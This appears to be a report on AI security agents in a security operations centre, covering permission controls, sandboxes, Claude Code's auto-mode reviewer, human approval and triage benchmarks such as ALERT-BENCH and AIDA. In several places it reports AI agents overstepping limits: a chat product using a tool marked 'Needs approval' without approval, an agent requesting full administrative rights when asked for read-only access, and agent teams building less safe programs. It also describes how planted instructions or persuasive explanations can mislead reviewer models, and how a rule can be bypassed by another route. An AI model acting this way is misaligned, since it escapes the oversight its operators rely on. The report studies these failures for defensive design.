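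Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering evidence from good engineering practice and the structure of the system as well as from tests. Combining these sources allowed stronger claims, but they often fell several orders of magnitude short of what critical systems needed. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they judged the message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to collect.

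Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His view seems right for security agents' routine actions. A SOC can reasonably hope to show that an agent locks the wrong account less than once in 100 or even 1,000 times, which is enough when a mistake costs a few hundred dollars.

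This evidence is not enough for an action that could stop the whole business. When evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini saw a choice between using the system with limited confidence, not using it, and openly accepting a less demanding requirement. The operator of a security agent can also reduce the loss from a mistake instead of trying to prove that mistakes are rare. An agent that can lock one account for an hour but cannot touch the payment server needs far less evidence to justify trusting it. If software outside the model enforces these restrictions, they still hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

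## What permission and oversight designs can guarantee

An operator can judge a control on a security agent by asking what would happen if the model made the worst possible choice. Suppose the model tries to delete a mailbox. If its credentials don't allow deletion, the attempt fails. The credentials are a hard limit, meaning one that holds whatever the model does. If the only safeguard is a second model that checks each action, the mailbox is safe only if that model correctly identifies the deletion as a mistake.

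An engineer can verify a hard limit by reading the configuration and trying the forbidden action on a test system. But trusting a judgement requires a record of trials, and those results may not predict how well it performs against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends building the hard limits first, then using training, instructions and automated checks to steer the agent within them.

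Hard limits can still fail if they are badly built. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up, but components it had written itself had flaws.

### Credentials and sandboxes

An agent's credentials limit what its tool calls can do. The suspicious-email agent could hold a read-only credential for searching login and mail records, and another that only allows it to lock accounts. If both expire when the case closes, a stolen copy stops working then.

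The agent does not need to hold the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code stores changes to a project. The agent has a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that it changes only the permitted branch of the code, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request. A SOC could put a similar proxy in front of its account system. The proxy might accept only requests for one-hour locks and refuse any request to lock an administrator's account.

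In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits on files and network connections, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. Anthropic stresses that a sandbox must restrict both. An agent could send out any file it can read if its network access were open, or undo the network restrictions if its file access were. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last setting would suit an agent that adds to case records.

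Sandboxing also reduces interruptions, because the agent can work freely inside the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84 percent, though that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent made. A SOC would probably see a smaller reduction, because much of a coding agent's work happens on files inside the sandbox, whereas an account lock takes effect in a system outside it.

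A sandbox can guarantee only the limits its operator sets. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed agent can still damage any folder it can write to and, if it has outgoing network access, leak data it can read. Approving a network destination also approves every function available there, including uploads. OpenAI says its network rules for its own use of Codex, its coding agent, allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

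Isolating a security agent could prevent the team that runs it from monitoring it live. When business customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork, Anthropic explained that the agent's isolation also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

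Permission rules apply before a tool call runs. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a call proceed, an ask rule makes it wait for a person, and a deny rule blocks it. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A company can therefore allow its agent to lock accounts in general but deny locks on administrators' accounts. Anthropic says deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

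These rules are hard limits because the program around the model enforces them. But a rule may cover only one of several routes to a resource. The University of Vermont explains that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through commands it runs, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Restricting the resource itself is safer. For example, an account system that refuses all deletion requests protects accounts from deletion however the request arrives.

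### Approval by a person

When an action matches an ask rule, the software is guaranteed to hold it until someone answers, but the answer may be wrong. In one Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

Good design can at least make clear what the person is approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the exact tool, item and recipient, taken from the system's records rather than the agent's description. If any of these changes after the approval, the system should check again. For example, the person should see "Lock this finance employee's account for one hour" rather than "secure the affected user."

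A person can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the session then switches to another mode, which either asks about each edit or hands most decisions to an automated reviewer. Accepting the plan therefore lifts the block on edits but doesn't confine the agent to the plan. If the user has made the prompt-skipping mode available in a session, the software doesn't block edits even during planning, and the agent is only instructed not to edit.

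Plan approval has a further weakness in an investigation, because the analyst approves the plan before the evidence is available. Even if "Lock any account with a suspicious login" is a sensible plan, the agent still decides which logins are suspicious. A SOC could make part of the plan binding by turning it into temporary rules. For example, until the case closes, the rules could limit the agent to searching the eleven recipients' records and locking their accounts.

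### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions

Automated action review puts a model in the approver's place. Claude Code's version is auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduced as the starting mode for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Each tool call passes through a fixed order of checks:

1. The user's allow, ask and deny rules settle any call they match. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
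2. Read-only actions and edits inside the working folder go ahead, with exceptions for certain protected files.
3. Every other call goes to the reviewer, a separate model.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another approach.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the review has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding. The second stage clears many harmless actions that the first flagged, but also a few dangerous ones.

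The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not read the results of tool calls, so text planted in a file or web page can't reach it directly. When Anthropic tested other arrangements, adding explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. The reviewer missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

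By default, the reviewer blocks actions that destroy data or send it to outsiders, weaken security (for instance, by disabling logs), use credentials the agent found, or affect shared systems. The user can override many of these blocks by specifically requesting the action. Anthropic also defines a category of "hard denies", which the reviewer should never approve, even on request. A hard deny still depends on a model recognising that an action belongs in the category.

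After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is there to ask, current versions leave the blocked action undone and let the agent keep working. A SOC that runs an agent overnight would therefore need its own way of passing blocked actions to the analyst on call.

This design would only partly fit the suspicious-email case, because the reviewer would receive the task and the proposed lock but not the login record that justifies it. Without that record, it could judge whether locking an account falls within a phishing investigation, but not whether this account is compromised. Claude Code lets operators attach notes to tool results for the reviewer to read, so a SOC could supply the missing login evidence. A trusted program would have to write the note, because any text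 copied from the email would expose the reviewer to whatever the attacker wrote.

Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, has a narrower role, in which a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI separates this reviewer from the agent doing the task because optimising an agent to finish a task pushes it towards treating approval as another obstacle. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists largely the same blocked actions as Anthropic, including searching for credentials and sending private data to untrusted destinations.

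Both systems depend on judgement, however strictly the software enforces each verdict. Anthropic says its auto mode does not guarantee safety. In an early test, auto mode let through 17 percent of a small set of real actions that went too far. The company still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Logs, rollback and stop controls

Logs don't prevent mistakes, but they let people find and correct them. The tools should write the log, because an agent's own summary is also model output. Even an accurate log can make an attack look normal. Anthropic points out that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator would also need to see what the agent read beforehand.

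Rollback means restoring an earlier state. Auto mode lets edits in the working folder skip review partly because users can inspect them in the project's version history. Rollback is dependable only if the agent can't alter the saved copy, and it repairs only some kinds of harm. An administrator can unlock an account in seconds, but that doesn't recover the morning of work the employee missed, and nobody can recall a leaked file.

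A stop button works without the model's cooperation if it ends the program or revokes its credentials, but not if it only sends the model a message saying "stop". Cowork's sandbox receives a separate credential for each session, so revoking that credential leaves the user's own access intact. But a stop button helps only once somebody uses it, and an agent can lock hundreds of accounts in ten minutes. If the lock tool accepts at most three requests an hour, the agent can lock at most three accounts in that time.

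### Permissions for the suspicious-email agent

The right control for each action depends on whether the company can reverse it and how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. The table sets this out for the suspicious-email agent, using the same invented losses as before for the account lock and the payment server.

| Action | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Cost of delay | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
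| Read logs | Changes nothing, but a leak is permanent | Exposure of staff data | The investigation stalls | Read-only credential for login and mail records; no prompt |
| Quarantine a message | Yes | A genuine email arrives late | More people may open the link | Allow rule for copies of the reported message; analysts can release them |
| Lock an account | Yes, apart from lost work | About $400 | An intruder keeps access | One-hour lock without approval after enough clean trials; hourly cap; no administrators |
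| Isolate a server | Yes, apart from lost business | About $50,000 for the payment server | The attack may spread | Ask rule: an analyst approves the named server |
| Delete data | Only from a backup the agent can't reach | Permanent loss, perhaps of evidence | Almost none after quarantine | No credential for it, plus a deny rule |

Isolating a server is the hardest case because both a mistake and a delay can be expensive. On the earlier figures for 300 clean trials (an expected loss of $400 against a $10 review), requiring approval to isolate the payment server stops being worthwhile once the average harm from waiting exceeds $390. Fast-spreading malware could easily do that much damage. But few companies will have 300 trials of disconnecting a payment server, so it may be better to let the agent take a smaller step without approval, such as blocking the server's connection to one suspicious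 address.

Automated review is most useful for actions that no rule clearly allows or forbids, such as quarantining messages that resemble the reported one but don't match it. It costs little and takes seconds, so even an imperfect reviewer can be worth having when the alternative is no review.

### What researchers propose and what products offer

Hard limits are difficult to find in a form that ordinary users can manage. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to spare users effort, for example by accepting plain-language permissions or predicting them from the task. Eleven express permissions in a formal notation with a precise meaning. Twelve enforce permissions through fixed code or by asking the user, without relying on a model's verdict, but none of the 21 systems does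 all three.

None of the 21 comes with a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner argue that such proofs are worth attempting because this code is a small part of an agent, and a proof would hold even if the rest were untrustworthy.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents (Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex) in May and June 2026. Four of them prompted users for approval at least occasionally, and often frequently. The alternatives to constant prompts gave users little control. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session. The researchers found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

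The most troubling result came from Claude's chat product, which sometimes used a tool set to "Needs approval" without getting approval, in one case to create an email draft. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' code, and all five products may have changed since, but the finding is a good reason for operators to test whether an agent set to ask for approval actually does so.

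Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) warn in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no product they studied has a principled way of narrowing it. Only six of Michael and Roesner's 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. An operator can give every permission an expiry date, so that somebody has to renew it deliberately.

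In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of 21 products and configurable boundaries in 16, but no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. They took this as evidence that people check actions more reliably than models do. Auto mode became a default four months later, which weakens their argument from industry practice. It doesn't show that the models' judgement is good enough for security work.

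### Scoring autonomy from code

Stein and colleagues tried out their code-reading method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers read the code and rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes:

- the actions it can take
- the environment it runs in
- how fixed and bounded its sequence of steps is
- how often it consults a person
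- how well people can observe it.

They looked for settings that determine whether code runs in an isolated container and whether an agent asks for human input always, never or only at the end. Eight of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for actions, generally because they could run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest rating for rarely or never consulting a person. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, which suggests that a vendor's defaults matter a great deal.

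The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa was 0.67 for the sequence of steps and only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings don't reveal. The method is therefore weakest on actions, which matter most to a SOC. The ratings are also coarse. The suspicious-email agent would get a middle rating for actions because it has ready-made tools for specific jobs, and an otherwise identical agent with a tool for deleting mailboxes would get the same rating.

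Code inspection is better for finding hard limits than for grading overall autonomy. A reader can confirm that the lock tool rejects administrators' accounts regardless of the model. The inspection has to include the credentials and the systems that accept them, because the agent's own code may not show either.

### The gap between permission and task

Operators often write limits in plain language, such as "never lock an executive's account". Anthropic says that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but "don't change what Claude Code allows". Auto mode's reviewer treats a user's stated boundary as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the boundary can disappear if the software has condensed a long conversation and dropped the message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises adding a deny rule.

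Even a perfectly enforced permission can be broader than the task requires. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control, which auto mode caught. When auto mode's reviewer misses such an action, it has usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A credential can't establish whether the user consented, because it records what an agent may do but not why.

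The operator can limit the agent's permissions to the case it is handling. For example, the lock tool could accept only accounts that the mail system lists as recipients of the reported email. The agent could still lock the wrong recipient's account, but not the account of someone who never received the email. The list must come from the mail system, because an agent that could edit it would be setting its own permissions.

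A series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the violation can be detected only from the file's history. The researchers call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which can be detected from the action alone.

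Some cumulative harms need only a counter, like the cap on hourly locks. Others require software that tracks where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every tool call and gives each new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. If an agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L is the set of a file's known sources. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. A gate then blocks both violations and unknowns.

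The researchers tested the gate on simulated office tasks with two small language models. Over 120 runs containing an attack, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with its memory of earlier steps and only 16 without it.

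The gate always blocks what the monitor flags, but the monitor can flag only what it can detect from its records. When the researchers removed some of those records, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations. The gate also blocked every action the monitor could not judge, so the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77 percent. A SOC's records are rarely complete, so a similar gate around a security agent would probably miss some violations and hold up some legitimate work.

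## How agents perform when tested on their own

Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but within those limits a SOC still depends on the agent's verdicts. The easiest evidence to gather about those verdicts comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers that agents attempt without human help. Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run. An operator who wants to let an agent close alerts by itself needs to know more, starting with whether the agent would give the same verdict if it saw the same alert again.

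### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Example from the suspicious-email case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, with the same kinds of action, in the same order, at a similar cost | The agent gives one verdict each time an engineer replays the email |
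| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | The login search times out, or its dates change format |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates right answers from wrong ones | Verdicts given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | The agent locks an administrator's account against company policy |

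Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

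Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

The researchers score outcome consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, the lowest possible score with five runs, while one that fails all five scores 1. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average, because it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck.

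Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of giving the right verdict each time it investigates a certain phishing email. Over five independent runs, the two extremes are:

at least one success: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97 percent

five successes: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent

A vendor could present this agent as almost perfect by counting only the best of five attempts. In a SOC that receives five such emails a week, the agent would handle all five correctly in only about one week in three. If an agent always solved the same 80 percent of cases and always failed the rest, the share of cases it solved at least once in five attempts and the share it solved all five times would both be 80 percent.

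### What improved and what did not

Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. It made moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many became less accurate when the instructions were reworded. Rewording an agent's standing instructions can therefore make its verdicts worse, even if the meaning stays the same.

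Consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. These results may overstate the agents' consistency, since the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum wherever the vendor allowed it.

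Agents' ability to separate their right answers from their wrong ones improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. This matters to any SOC that plans to review only the verdicts for which its agent reports low confidence. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence every time and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an analyst decide which verdicts to check.

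Errors in the answer key distort these measurements. Agents looked more overconfident on the original τ-bench tasks than on the corrected set, because a wrong key marks some confident, correct answers as wrong. A SOC that tests an agent on cases its analysts have closed faces the same problem wherever an analyst misjudged a case.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. The first is that doing so adds nothing, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for perfect agents but point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. The second objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool. They reply that users should weight the metrics to suit the job. For alert triage, consistent verdicts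 are desirable, but a fixed order of searches matters much less, and an agent that can vary its approach may cope better when one search fails.

The study uses one agent design for each of two benchmarks, neither of them about security. Its most useful advice for a SOC is to require more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to an analyst who checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

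### Five agent designs on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests the triage decision itself. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded computer and network logs through a working log system, which raises alerts as it would in a company. The logs come from a public data set in which an attacker scans a web server for hidden directories and weaknesses, then tries to gain more privileges. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it. The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack.

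Some other security benchmarks leave out part of that job. As Tsegai and colleagues describe them, CyberSOCEval covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. ExCyTIn-Bench has agents query security logs, but only to answer set questions about an attack. SIABench tests triage, but it gives the agent a selected recording of network traffic along with the alert, so the agent doesn't have to search the wider logs for evidence.

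The researchers compared five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools:

- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three tool calls and gives a verdict.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search, with up to five calls.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
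- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and then revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best at triage but still missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification did worst, missing 70.2 percent even though it used more than six times as much text per alert.

The model and tools were capable of catching many of the missed attacks. Between them, the five designs escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88 percent, whereas the best single design caught 60 percent. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would still miss 26 attacks, and it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts.

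### Why the agents missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues searched the records of all 6,235 investigations for patterns and found three.

The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it dismissed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a name. Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving a single record. They were right in 937 of those cases, or 82 percent. Dismissing the same number of alerts at random would have been right about as often, because 82 percent of all the alerts in the sample were harmless.

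Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct dismissals into false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification often dismissed real attacks that it had first identified correctly. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

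Four of the agent designs also made fewer successful searches, on average, before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissal ought to require more evidence, because an escalated alert goes to an analyst who can correct a mistake, while nobody may ever look at a dismissed one again.

An operator can look for all three patterns in an agent's logs without knowing which alerts were real attacks. For example, a SOC could list every alert its agent closed after finding no records and send those to an analyst.

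### AIDA, a redesigned system

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides each investigation among four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to gather and proposes a verdict, citing the records that support it.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
3. The Adversary, working in a separate session, sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It challenges the verdict if the evidence contradicts it or if something important is missing.
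4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack. It can dismiss one only if there is a positive reason to believe the activity is harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

One alert in the test concerned a successful login to an employee's mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes and proposed, with 95 percent confidence, that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

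On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attacks (7 of 225) and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts. A system that caught every attack would have to escalate at least 18.0 percent, the share of alerts that were attack-related. On average, an alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. AIDA made more than twice as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation, and it always retrieved at least one record before deciding an attack alert.

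Most of the improvement in catching attacks probably came from the Strategist rather than the debate. In the full test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to cancel a false alarm. The researchers also tested the system with components removed in turn, on a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 but raised only one false alarm, and it used more than five times as much text as the Strategist alone.

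The Strategist's instructions include warnings that dismissing an alert is riskier than escalating it, and that finding no related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless. They also list signs of scanning, such as request paths and the names of attackers' tools, that can justify escalation on their own. Tsegai and colleagues gave every system the same model and tools, but they do not report giving the five earlier designs these warnings. If they didn't, a few sentences of instructions may account for much of the difference between AIDA and those designs. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which would have helped it recognise this attacker's habits.

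### How a simple lookup would have scored

By the paper's count, two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would therefore catch those 220 without reading the logs. The table compares this program with AIDA and with the best and worst of the five earlier designs, using counts calculated from the published figures.

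| System | Attack alerts caught (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 67 | 69 | 70.2% | 0.371 |
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 40.4% | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 | 3.1% | 0.958 |
| Lookup by rule | 220 | 0 | 2.2% | 0.989 |

The lookup beats AIDA on every measure, but it has an unfair advantage because its two rules were chosen using the test answers. That advantage may be small. If the 170 alerts set aside for development had a similar mix, about 30 were attacks, enough to write the same lookup before the test began.

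The lookup is unsuitable for deployment. In most companies, broken links and faulty programs also cause web server errors, so the two rules would raise many false alarms. Its score is a reason to doubt how much this sample can establish, because a system could do very well on it by recognising one type of alert, without investigating anything. AIDA's 3.1 percent is therefore weak evidence that it can investigate attacks in general. It caught one of the five attack alerts from other phases (three service scans and two attempts to gain privileges). However, three of its seven misses had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from times and process numbers.

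The agents in the five earlier designs dismissed a large share of the attack alerts, even though nearly all of those alerts shared an obvious feature. The reasons are visible in the agents' records.

Most of the sample's 225 attack alerts come from two bursts of scanning by one attacker, so they are far from independent trials. Each system saw each alert only once, so the test did not measure consistency. The recordings also date from 2022 or earlier, so the attacker was not trying to mislead an agent. AIDA's results depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, it scored an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but only 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

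A second recording, which includes more serious activity such as password cracking and data theft, provides some reassurance. Only about 6 percent of its 337 alerts were attack-related. With unchanged instructions, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. This is a better test, but with one miss in 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The paper doesn't give a full count by detection rule for this recording, so readers can't check whether a lookup would have done as well.

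Real alert queues contain far fewer attacks than either recording. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one SOC where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If AIDA had the same error rates at that SOC, it would reduce 10,000 alerts to about 118, with about 120 false alarms for every attack it caught.

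The same survey reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small subset came from working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing triage systems with simple baselines, such as ranking alerts by the severity that the detection software assigns. They also recommend testing on later data than the developers used, because a random split can put alerts from the same attack in both the training and test data. An operator can do both with little effort. If a lookup table built on January's alerts performs as well as the agent on February's alerts, the operator doesn't need the agent for those alerts and should test it on the ones the lookup table gets wrong.

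### Challengers, judges and teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having agents critique each other's work did not reliably make teams of agents safer, which seems to conflict with AIDA's success with a separate challenger.

The researchers' main experiments gave agents a programming job with conflicting goals. In one, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. The researchers measured how far the finished program favoured safety. They compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude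 models.

Teams usually built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

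Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave problems to each other. Programmers kept to their own modules, so teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed harm less often and fixed less of what they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, but the evidence was weaker for the news task.

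Peer review didn't reliably fix the problem, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because AIDA's challenger, the Adversary, made little measurable difference. Without it, F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.946, a difference well within chance, and the system used less than half as much text. Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision, and false alarms rose from one to nine. The measurable benefit came from giving the decision to a component that had neither proposed the verdict nor argued against it. AIDA also has a written rule, equivalent to the safety document, that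 dismissal needs stronger evidence than escalation.

For a SOC, both results support making one component responsible for the whole case. Suppose one agent reads the suspicious email, a second checks the logins and a third examines the employee's laptop. Each could correctly report finding nothing conclusive, and the case could be closed even though the three findings together point to an attack. A fourth agent that comments on each report wouldn't necessarily help. An agent that must decide the case and can order more searches is more likely to notice the pattern. The evidence for this is still limited, since AIDA's Judge never ordered a second round in the main test and Srinivasan and colleagues did not study alert triage.

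### Newer models: consistency and cheating

GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, is out of date, and so are the newest models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. Two recent sets of tests cover the models that an operator could buy in late 2026, though neither consists of security alerts.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated how often it would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for sixteen right answers in a row.

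The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but they got all sixteen answers right for only 86 percent of groups on average. The gap was wider for others, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2 percent on a single try and 63.0 percent on all sixteen.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, with 97.8 percent average accuracy and 92.4 percent of questions answered correctly all sixteen times. If its errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶). It was higher because the model nearly always failed the same few questions. Such failures are easier to plan around if the operator can find them. But Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so knowing that an agent misreads one alert may reveal little about how it handles similar alerts.

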